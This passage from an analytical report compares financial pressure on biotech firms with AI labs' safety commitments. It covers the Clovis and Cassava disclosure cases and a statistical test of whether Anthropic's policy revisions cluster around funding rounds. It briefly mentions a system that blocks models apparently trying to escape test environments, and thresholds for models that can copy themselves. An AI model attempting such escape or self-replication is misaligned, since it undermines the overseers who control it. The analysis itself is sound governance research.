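With invented values of $200 million for X, $24 million for I, $6 million for A and $10 million for b, shareholders would want at least a 15% chance of success, but the manager would continue with 10%. A company with no cash would have to raise the money for the trial from investors, who would need at least a 12% chance of success to break even on average. A shortage of cash would therefore prevent some of the trials that shareholders would reject, while a manager with enough cash could run them all.

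Guedj and Scharfstein tested this on 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They counted a company as early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million. The table divides the early-stage companies by how much cash they had. Some of the counts are calculated from the study's percentages.

| | Established companies | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
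|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies with plenty of cash were the most likely to continue developing their drugs and had the worst results. In their Phase II trials, tumours shrank in 4% of patients, compared with 12% at established companies. Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 9% of those from early-stage companies and 29% of those from established companies.

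Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that early-stage companies' long shots paid more when they succeeded, which would have been a reason to continue with them. Their drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and allowing for market size made no real difference. Early-stage companies also sold less of the drugs they launched, though this comparison rests on only seven launches, and established companies probably had better sales teams.

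Other researchers think large companies succeed more often because they have more experience running trials. Experience can't easily explain why early-stage companies with more cash did worse than those with less. But it's unclear whether having cash led companies to run trials, because a company may have decided to run the next trial before raising the cash. The most striking result, one success in 31, also comes from a small group.

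Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers kept developing drugs because they had the money and little else to work on, even though shareholders would often have gained if they had stopped. This is a different problem from investor pressure. An alliance, usually with a large drug company, backed about 63% of the early-stage companies' drugs, but this made almost no difference to whether a drug moved forward.

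The result also weakens the argument that money helps a company keep a promise to pause. A company with plenty of cash can afford to stop, but it can also continue without convincing outsiders that it should. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on one kind of product, much as early-stage biotech companies do, while Google and Meta can fall back on advertising, so the argument implies that Google and Meta should find it easier to hold back a model. But Google DeepMind weakened its pause promise before Anthropic did, so competition may matter more among labs than it did among these drug developers.

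### What companies leave out

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that explains why. For years most of these letters were confidential, so investors had to rely on what the company told them.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) compares 61 FDA letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. The researchers could read the letters because they worked at the FDA. They divided the letters into 687 statements and found 93 of them (14%) in the press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases matched none of the statements in the corresponding letter.

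The 14% figure makes the omissions look worse than they were, because a short press release can't cover every point in a long letter and many points would not interest investors. Two kinds of omission are harder to excuse. The FDA asked for a new safety or effectiveness trial in 32 letters, and 13 of those companies did not mention the request. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company told the public.

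Companies disclosed even less when the FDA found an application too poor to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 such refusals. The applicants made 16 of them public and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, although most were scientific. Some of the applicants may have had no public shareholders to inform.

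Both studies measure what companies left out but not why, so they can't show that a need for money caused the omissions. They do show that a company can disclose a great deal and still omit what matters most. Lang and Lundholm's finding that ordinary listed firms disclose more before they sell shares is therefore not evidence that investors get a complete picture.

The FDA could have settled the matter by publishing the letters. Its transparency task force proposed this in 2010, but companies objected that the law protected confidential information about unapproved drugs (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

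The FDA changed course in July 2025 and published more than 200 complete response letters. The release disclosed less than its size suggested, because all the letters concerned drugs the agency had later approved and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the FDA released 89 new letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly. The law firm Debevoise warned companies in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that investors could now compare a company's statements with the reasons in the FDA's letters and cite any differences in court.

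The FDA suspended the policy in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned for a larger role in the process and for full redaction of confidential information. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency posted 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause. The agency has proposed a rule that would give it more power to publish the letters. Until such a rule takes effect, companies can't be sure that the FDA will publish future letters.

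### Clovis Oncology

Clovis was a Colorado company whose most important product was rociletinib, an experimental lung cancer drug. Investors judged the drug largely by its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Clovis Oncology, Inc., Patrick J. Mahaffy, and Erle T. Mast* (2018) describes what the company told investors and what its managers allegedly knew. *Medina v. Clovis Oncology, Inc. et al*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado in a shareholder lawsuit, also describes what Clovis told the FDA. The judge had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

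| Date in 2015 | Response rate | Who received the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May | 60% | Investors |
| 9 June | 50% | The FDA, in a private meeting |
| Early July | 42% | Clovis's chief executive and finance chief |
| July | 60% | Buyers of new shares |
| October | 28% | The FDA, at its request |
| November | 28% | The public |

Clovis sold 4.1 million shares in July at $78 each and raised about $298 million after costs. When it disclosed the lower figure in November, its share price fell about 70%. Clovis stopped developing the drug the following May.

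The 60% figure counted real tumour shrinkage, but according to the shareholders, it included patients whose tumours had shrunk on one scan, without a second scan to confirm it. Clovis had agreed before the trial to follow an international standard that requires confirmation, usually about four weeks later. The standard limited Clovis's freedom to choose a flattering definition, and investors and officials could later compare the company's figure against it.

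Clovis had a strong reason to raise money that summer. It had no sales revenue, lost $72 million in the second quarter and faced a rival drug from AstraZeneca. It had also just begun its application to the FDA, which is a normal time to raise money for a launch. Neither document shows that managers chose July to sell shares before the bad news came out, and the SEC did not need to prove that they had. Its enforcement co-director said in the SEC's *Biopharmaceutical Company, Executives Charged With Misleading Investors About Cancer Drug* (2018) that the available data "should have alerted them" to the error.

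Clovis agreed to pay $20 million, about 7% of what it had raised. The chief executive agreed to pay $250,000. The former finance chief agreed to a $100,000 penalty and to give up about $454,000 linked to the sale of Clovis shares at inflated prices. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. Clovis also agreed to settle the shareholders' lawsuit for $142 million, about seven times what it agreed to pay the regulator.

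### Cassava Sciences

Cassava, a Texas company, depended on one potential Alzheimer's drug, simufilam. In May 2020 it announced that the drug had failed the main test in a Phase II trial of 64 patients, and Cassava's shares fell from $7.61 to $1.63 in a day. A European laboratory had measured seven chemical signs of the disease in patients' spinal fluid and found that simufilam had no meaningful effect on them. Cassava's staff and outside scientists distrusted the results because the measurements varied so much.

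The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cassava then asked Hoau-Yan Wang, a university professor who had co-invented the drug and was a paid consultant to the company, to analyse the samples again. It also alleges that a Cassava executive, Lindsay Burns, had already sent Wang statistics that let him work out which treatment about a third of the patients had received. According to the complaint, the new results showed a significant improvement in every measure, and Cassava announced them on 14 September as the work of "an academic lab" under blinded conditions, meaning that nobody analysing the samples knew who had received the drug.

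Cassava also reported better memory in patients who took the drug. In the full results, patients on the placebo made 3.4 fewer errors after 28 days, those on the lower dose made 2.8 fewer, and those on the higher dose did not improve. Burns, who knew which patients had taken the drug, removed the best and worst performers from the analysis until the drug appeared to help. Cassava then told investors that the placebo group had made about 1.5 fewer errors, the lower-dose group 5.7 fewer and the higher-dose group 4.5 fewer. It said in some documents that it had removed "the most and least impaired subjects", but not that these were 40% of the patients.

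Its shares more than doubled that day, from $3.40 to $8.41. It raised about $70 million in November 2020 and more than $190 million after filing for another share sale in February 2021.

The complaint contains the most direct evidence of financial pressure in either case. Several banks had told Cassava that it could not raise enough money for Phase III until it announced the Phase II results. The complaint does not show that the banks asked for favourable results, but a company that had just lost most of its market value would have known that it needed them. The SEC accused Cassava and its executives of negligence, while it found that Wang had manipulated data.

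Cassava agreed to a $40 million penalty, about 15% of what it had raised. Its founder and former chief executive, Remi Barbier, agreed to pay $175,000, Burns $85,000 and Wang $50,000 (SEC, 2024). Barbier also accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company, and Burns accepted a five-year ban. All four settled without admitting the allegations.

Clovis disclosed its lower response rate about four months after selling shares, while Cassava took almost four years to tell investors in a filing that it had excluded 40% of patients. Securities law protected investors in both companies. One likely reason Clovis disclosed sooner is that the FDA was reviewing its drug for approval and asked for the confirmed response rate, whereas Cassava had years of trials ahead before it could apply.

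Two cases can't show how common such conduct is, because the SEC pursues companies it suspects of breaking the law. They are more useful as examples of how a disclosure can mislead. Both companies ran real trials, and the alleged deception was largely in how they selected, defined or described the results.

### Promises to report and to test

A pause commitment concerns what a lab will do later, so the most relevant evidence from drug companies is their record of meeting obligations after a trial or an approval. Since 2007, US law has required many trial sponsors to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of the trial's completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% overall.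 The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

Investor pressure can't be the main reason for these delays, because the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Organisations that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few, so experience and administrative staff probably matter. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021, and a duty that nobody enforces seems to work best where an organisation already has staff whose job is to comply.

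The confirmatory trial is a closer match to a lab's promise. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, if the company promises a further trial to show that patients benefit. This creates a risk of time inconsistency. The company needs the promise to get its drug approved, but once the drug is on sale, the trial costs money and could end the revenue.

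Many of these trials run late. The US health department's inspector general found that companies had not finished the required trials for 104 of 278 accelerated approvals (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, 2022). For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in some cases by more than five years.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 43%.

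Some delays aren't the company's fault. When doctors can already prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Most companies did eventually keep their promise, which is better than a simple theory of time inconsistency would predict. They had a reason to, because the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company doesn't complete the trial.

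That threat can be slow to work. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug's owner contested its removal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval, when the company still has the most to gain by cooperating.

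### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The main difference is that drug companies need regulatory approval to sell a drug, while US AI labs generally need no such approval to release a model. Clovis raised money with a misleading figure, but it still could not sell rociletinib without convincing the FDA. If an AI lab convinced itself or its investors that weak safeguards were good enough, its model could reach millions of users before anyone else checked them.

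In biotech, an outside body also holds the evidence. Lurie and colleagues could compare companies' press releases with rejection letters because the FDA had written them. The nearest equivalent for an AI lab is METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted risk report, but Anthropic chose to grant that access and limited what METR could discuss. An investor or journalist who doubts a lab's account of its tests usually has nothing to compare it with.

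AI labs have no agreed standard for measuring how dangerous a model is, as drug companies have for measuring tumours. Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026 on its own authority, whereas a drug company that changed its definition of success in the middle of a trial would have to explain the change to the FDA. Anthropic did announce the change and give its reasons, so comparing it to Cassava would be unfair.

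The enforcement cases are relevant to only some of what labs publish. Clovis and Cassava allegedly misdescribed results they already had. A lab could do the same in a risk report or a stock market filing. Deleting a pause commitment is different because a lab can do it without saying anything false.

Clovis and Cassava also differed from Anthropic and OpenAI in having no products to sell, so bad news about one drug threatened the whole company. The two labs already have large revenues, so their managers should feel less desperate than Cassava's did in the summer of 2020. A young lab with no revenue and a single model in training would resemble Clovis and Cassava much more closely, and would be more likely to behave like the companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study.

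The lesson from biotech that transfers best is to look for the effects of financial pressure in test results as well as in written policies. People who study AI labs have concentrated on dropped promises, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy. In biotech, much of the trouble was in how companies presented test results: which patients they counted, which measure they reported and which of the FDA's objections they left out. Karnofsky describes the same kind of risk in his account of pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. A lab could leave its safety framework unchanged through a funding round and still weaken it by testing less thoroughly or interpreting ambiguous results in its own favor.

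Labs could adopt two remedies from drug regulation. They could publish their tests and pass marks before training a model, as drug companies do with trial protocols, and they could give the full results to a body that decides for itself what to release. The record of late trial reports suggests that neither would achieve much without enforcement. Penalties would also have to be in proportion to the money raised. Clovis paid the SEC 7% of the money it had raised, and Cassava paid 15%. The same percentages of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 would be about $4.6 billion and $10 billion, while California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

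The 2022 change to accelerated approval lets the FDA require a company to begin its confirmatory trial before it can sell the drug, a control over timing that penalties alone don't provide. The equivalent for a lab would be to finish the safeguards for a dangerous capability before releasing a model that has it, or before training the model if the danger is theft. Anthropic's old pause rule aimed at this, but Anthropic could remove the rule on its own, whereas a drug company can't cancel its confirmatory trial by changing its own policy.

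## Comparing the cases: do safety policies change when labs raise money?

Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their main safety frameworks nine times in total. That is far fewer cases than the hundreds of drugs and contracts that biotech researchers have compared, but enough for a rough test. If labs change their policies when they raise money, revisions should fall near funding events more often than expected by chance. Five of Anthropic's eight revisions fell near funding events, compared with about four expected by chance. The individual cases are more useful than the count because some come with contracts or testimony about causes.

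### The dates

A funding event here means an announcement that outside investors will buy shares in a lab, or a public step towards a stock market listing. This excludes debt, computing contracts, employee share sales and the private round that OpenAI was still negotiating in autumn 2026.

Some of these events are parts of one deal. Amazon made its first promise on 25 September 2023 (Fortune, *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic*, 2023). Day and Metz's *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (2024) describes the next payment, six months later, as the completion of that deal. Google's first investment also came in stages, with $500 million up front and $1.5 billion over time (The Star, *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic*, 2023). Amazon's $4 billion of November 2024 was new money (Fortune, *Amazon just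 threw another $4 billion at startup Anthropic*, 2024). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* gives only the month for three later rounds, so the calculations use the 15th of the month for each.

Anthropic dates its revisions in a changelog at the end of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The table marks each revision as stronger, weaker or mixed compared with the previous version, based first on the rules about when a company must stop, delay or secure a model. A revision is mixed if those rules moved both ways or in no clear direction. Reporting and oversight count only where those rules did not change, so RSP 3.0 is marked weaker despite its new risk reports.

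| Date | Lab | Funding event | Framework revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Sep 2023 | Anthropic | | RSP 1.0: first version |
| 25 Sep 2023 | Anthropic | Amazon, up to $4 billion | |
| 27 Oct 2023 | Anthropic | Google, up to $2 billion | |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI | | Preparedness Framework: first version |
| 27 Mar 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon, $2.75 billion | |
| 2 Oct 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion round | |
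| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic | | RSP 2.0: mixed |
| 22 Nov 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon, $4 billion | |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion round | |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic | | RSP 2.1: mixed |
| 31 Mar 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion round | |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | | Preparedness Framework 2: mixed |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | | RSP 2.2: weaker |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion round | |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion round | |
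| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | | RSP 3.0: weaker |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion round | |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | | RSP 3.1: mixed |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon, $5 billion | |
| 24 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Google, $10 billion | |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | | RSP 3.2: stronger |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | | RSP 3.3: mixed |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion round | |
| 1 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Confidential draft S-1 | |
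| 8 Jun 2026 | OpenAI | Confidential draft S-1 | |
| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | | RSP 3.4: weaker |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Public S-1 | |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Shares begin trading | |

### What chance would produce

The period for Anthropic covers the 1,173 days from the day after it published its first RSP to 5 December 2026. Of these, 547 fall within 30 days of at least one of Anthropic's thirteen funding events. If funding had no connection with policy, each revision would have a probability p of 547 ÷ 1,173, or 47%, of falling on one of those 547 days.

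The binomial formula gives the probability that at least k of n revisions land in a window:

P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of [n! ÷ (i!(n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Five of the eight revisions fall inside the window. By chance alone, the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven and eight falling inside are 18.8%, 8.2%, 2.0% and 0.2%, so the probability of five or more is 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other windows and for the three weakening revisions alone.

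| Revisions | Window | Share of days covered | Inside | Expected by chance | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 30 days either side | 47% | 5 | 3.7 | 29% |
| All eight | 14 days either side | 27% | 3 | 2.1 | 36% |
| All eight | 30 days before | 26% | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| All eight | 30 days after | 27% | 3 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Three weaker | 30 days either side | 47% | 1 | 1.4 | 85% |
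| Three weaker | 14 days either side | 27% | 1 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Three weaker | 30 days before | 26% | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Three weaker | 30 days after | 27% | 1 | 0.8 | 61% |

The weakening revisions matter most for the claim, and they do not cluster around funding events. Only RSP 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment, came within 30 days of one.

If labs use safety promises to attract investors, they should strengthen them before a raise, whereas if their commitments are time-inconsistent, they should weaken them afterwards. RSP 3.2, the only revision marked as stronger, came 29 days before one funding round but also five days after Google's investment, so it counts as both a revision before a raise and a revision after one. Anthropic published its first RSP six days before Amazon's first investment, which is consistent with signaling to investors, but that version can't count in the test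 because the period studied starts on its publication date.

Counting different events changes the figure but not the overall conclusion. Leaving out Amazon's March 2024 payment, because it completed an older deal, lowers the figure from 29% to 20%. Adding the Microsoft and Nvidia investments that preceded the February 2026 round could raise it to about 40%.

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework only once, 15 days after it announced the $40 billion round. OpenAI's four windows cover 23% of the days since the first version, so it is unremarkable that one revision fell within a window. The revision came one day too late for the narrower 14-day window, although OpenAI received the first $10 billion on the day of the revision.

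Both labs also wrote separate frameworks for California's SB 53, and both gave the law as their reason. Only OpenAI's was inside a window. If these frameworks are counted anyway, seven of eleven documents are inside a window. Chance would put between four and five there on average, and at least seven 12% of the time.

### Why the count is weak evidence

Eight revisions are enough to reveal only a very strong pattern. At least seven would have to fall inside the 30-day windows for the pattern to have less than a one in twenty probability of arising by chance, which is the usual standard. If funding raised each revision's probability of falling inside a window from 47% to 70%, the test would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time. Only three revisions weakened a policy, and all three would fall inside the windows by chance 10% of the time. The result therefore doesn't support the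 claim that funding changes policy, but it doesn't rule the claim out.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of window. RSP 2.0 came 38 days before a funding event, and RSP 3.4 came 37 days after one. A 38-day window would therefore include seven of the eight revisions, which has a probability of about 7% by chance, and someone could present that as suggestive. The only objection to using 38 days instead of 30 is that no one would choose 38 before seeing the dates.

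Anthropic also raised money and revised its policy much more often in 2026 than before, and growth could explain both. A larger company needs more capital, and its more capable models put more strain on its rules. In 2026, the 30-day windows cover 69% of days and contain four of the five revisions, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. Before 2026, they cover 37% of days and contain one of the three revisions, compared with 1.1 expected. Treating the two periods separately raises the total expected inside the windows to 4.6, close to the actual five.

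Google DeepMind and Meta offer another check, since they are unlikely to revise their own policies because of Anthropic's fundraising. Yet at least three of their four revisions since the start of 2025 also fall within 30 days of an Anthropic funding event. The fourth may too, depending on the exact day of Anthropic's March 2025 round.

The dates are poor guides to when people made decisions. Google's $10 billion investment, announced in April 2026, valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the same as its valuation in the February round before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The two-month-old price suggests that the announcement date is weak evidence of when the two companies began to talk. Policies also take months to write, as the long drafting of RSP 3.0 showed. Wider windows would allow for these delays, but windows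 of 90 days on either side would cover about 95% of the period, so nearly every revision would fall inside one, whatever its cause.

A strict reader might count both RSP 2.0 and RSP 2.1 as weaker. RSP 2.0 added a threshold for AI research but turned an older one, for models able to survive and copy themselves, into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation. With RSP 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests in advance. If both versions counted as weaker, two of five weakening revisions would fall inside the 30-day windows, slightly below the 2.3 expected, so the stricter classification would not produce a cluster.

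A bigger omission is all the changes labs make outside their frameworks. Anthropic logs changes to its safety goals separately from the RSP. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and built a system to block models that appear to be trying to escape a test environment, but neither change appears in the changelog.

The most important recent change is also missing. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It had also delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic thus strengthened its safety measures just after raising money, whereas time inconsistency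 predicts that it would weaken them.

How much the waiting period strengthens the policy is open to dispute. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors, but it quotes no investor, and no one at Anthropic, saying so. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near a canyon. Even over the six generations of models that Häggström assumes for his argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so it may not last. Counting it and the September promise to admit outside evaluators would put six of ten changes inside the 30-day windows, with a probability of 30%.

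### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the biotech companies, which made a different kind of promise.

| Case | Funding | Direct evidence of investor pressure | Other causes present | Outcome for the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Private rounds, partly conditional | Strong: SoftBank published its condition | Competition, attorneys general | Lost profit caps; gained firmer powers for the safety committee |
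| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, 2025 | $40 billion private round | None | Learning, competition, approaching thresholds | Mixed, with a new exception for rivals' releases |
| Frameworks for SB 53, 2025–26 | Private rounds, planned listings | None | New law | Detailed promises stayed voluntary |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | $30 billion private round | None, though staff described the commercial cost | Competition, approaching thresholds, learning | Dropped |
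| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Private investors, then a $65 billion round | Some: a few small investors objected, and others wanted a settlement | Government pressure, support from staff and customers | Kept |
| OpenAI's postponed listing, 2026 | Private money while the listing waited | Indirect: Altman's remarks about shareholders | Security breach, approaching thresholds, markets, legal exposure | Some training stopped for weeks; framework rewrite unfinished |
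| Anthropic's listing, 2026 | Stock market | None | Securities law, outside evaluators, approaching thresholds | One threshold loosened in July; better disclosure and a training delay in November |
| Google DeepMind, 2025–26 | Parent company | None | Competition | Pause made optional, then dropped |
| Meta, 2026 | Parent company | None | Competition, product launch | Pause weakened, more risks covered |
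| xAI, 2025 | Private rounds | None | Product launch | Model released above the company's own limit |

The best evidence of investor pressure comes from OpenAI, which changed its structure because investors made funding conditional on it. The count barely reflects this because a change of structure is not a revision of a safety framework. It does include the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, which came twelve days after a funding round. Anthropic's staff had been discussing that change for a year and no investor is known to have asked for it, so the timing alone would be misleading evidence of investor pressure.

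The conditions that investors are known to have set concern ownership, profits and growth, never the text of a safety framework. SoftBank wanted a different division of OpenAI's profits. *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Amazon made up to $20 billion of later investment in Anthropic conditional on commercial milestones. Google made up to $30 billion conditional on performance targets. A long pause could make a lab miss such targets, so investors have little need to set more specific conditions.

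Both labs also dropped promises to pause. Anthropic did so with $30 billion of new money, while Google DeepMind dropped a weaker promise without any funding rounds. Both labs faced competition, but only Anthropic was raising outside money, so competition better explains why both dropped their promises. Fundraising may still have influenced Anthropic's decision.

Promises tended to hold up best when someone outside the company could impose serious consequences for breaking them. Attorneys general protected the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. Customers, staff and the press were watching when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. xAI had the clearest numerical limit of any lab, but no one with power over the company enforced it.

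Anthropic's two largest opportunities to relax were the February round and the November listing. It weakened its policy after the first and became more cautious after the second. The decisions involved different lengths of delay, and a lab could sensibly accept a delay of weeks but refuse a pause of years. Securities law and public alarm about AI had also become stronger influences by November.

The same decisions are some evidence against Altman's worry that public shareholders would make it harder to put safety first. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic announced its delay a week after its shares fell below the offer price. But one short delay at a founder-controlled company is weak evidence of how OpenAI or other listed labs would behave.

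The cases also differ in part from Amodei's account of how competition affects safety standards. He says that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition can also lower standards, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. Published safety frameworks did spread from lab to lab in the way he describes, but one lab after another has weakened its promise to pause.
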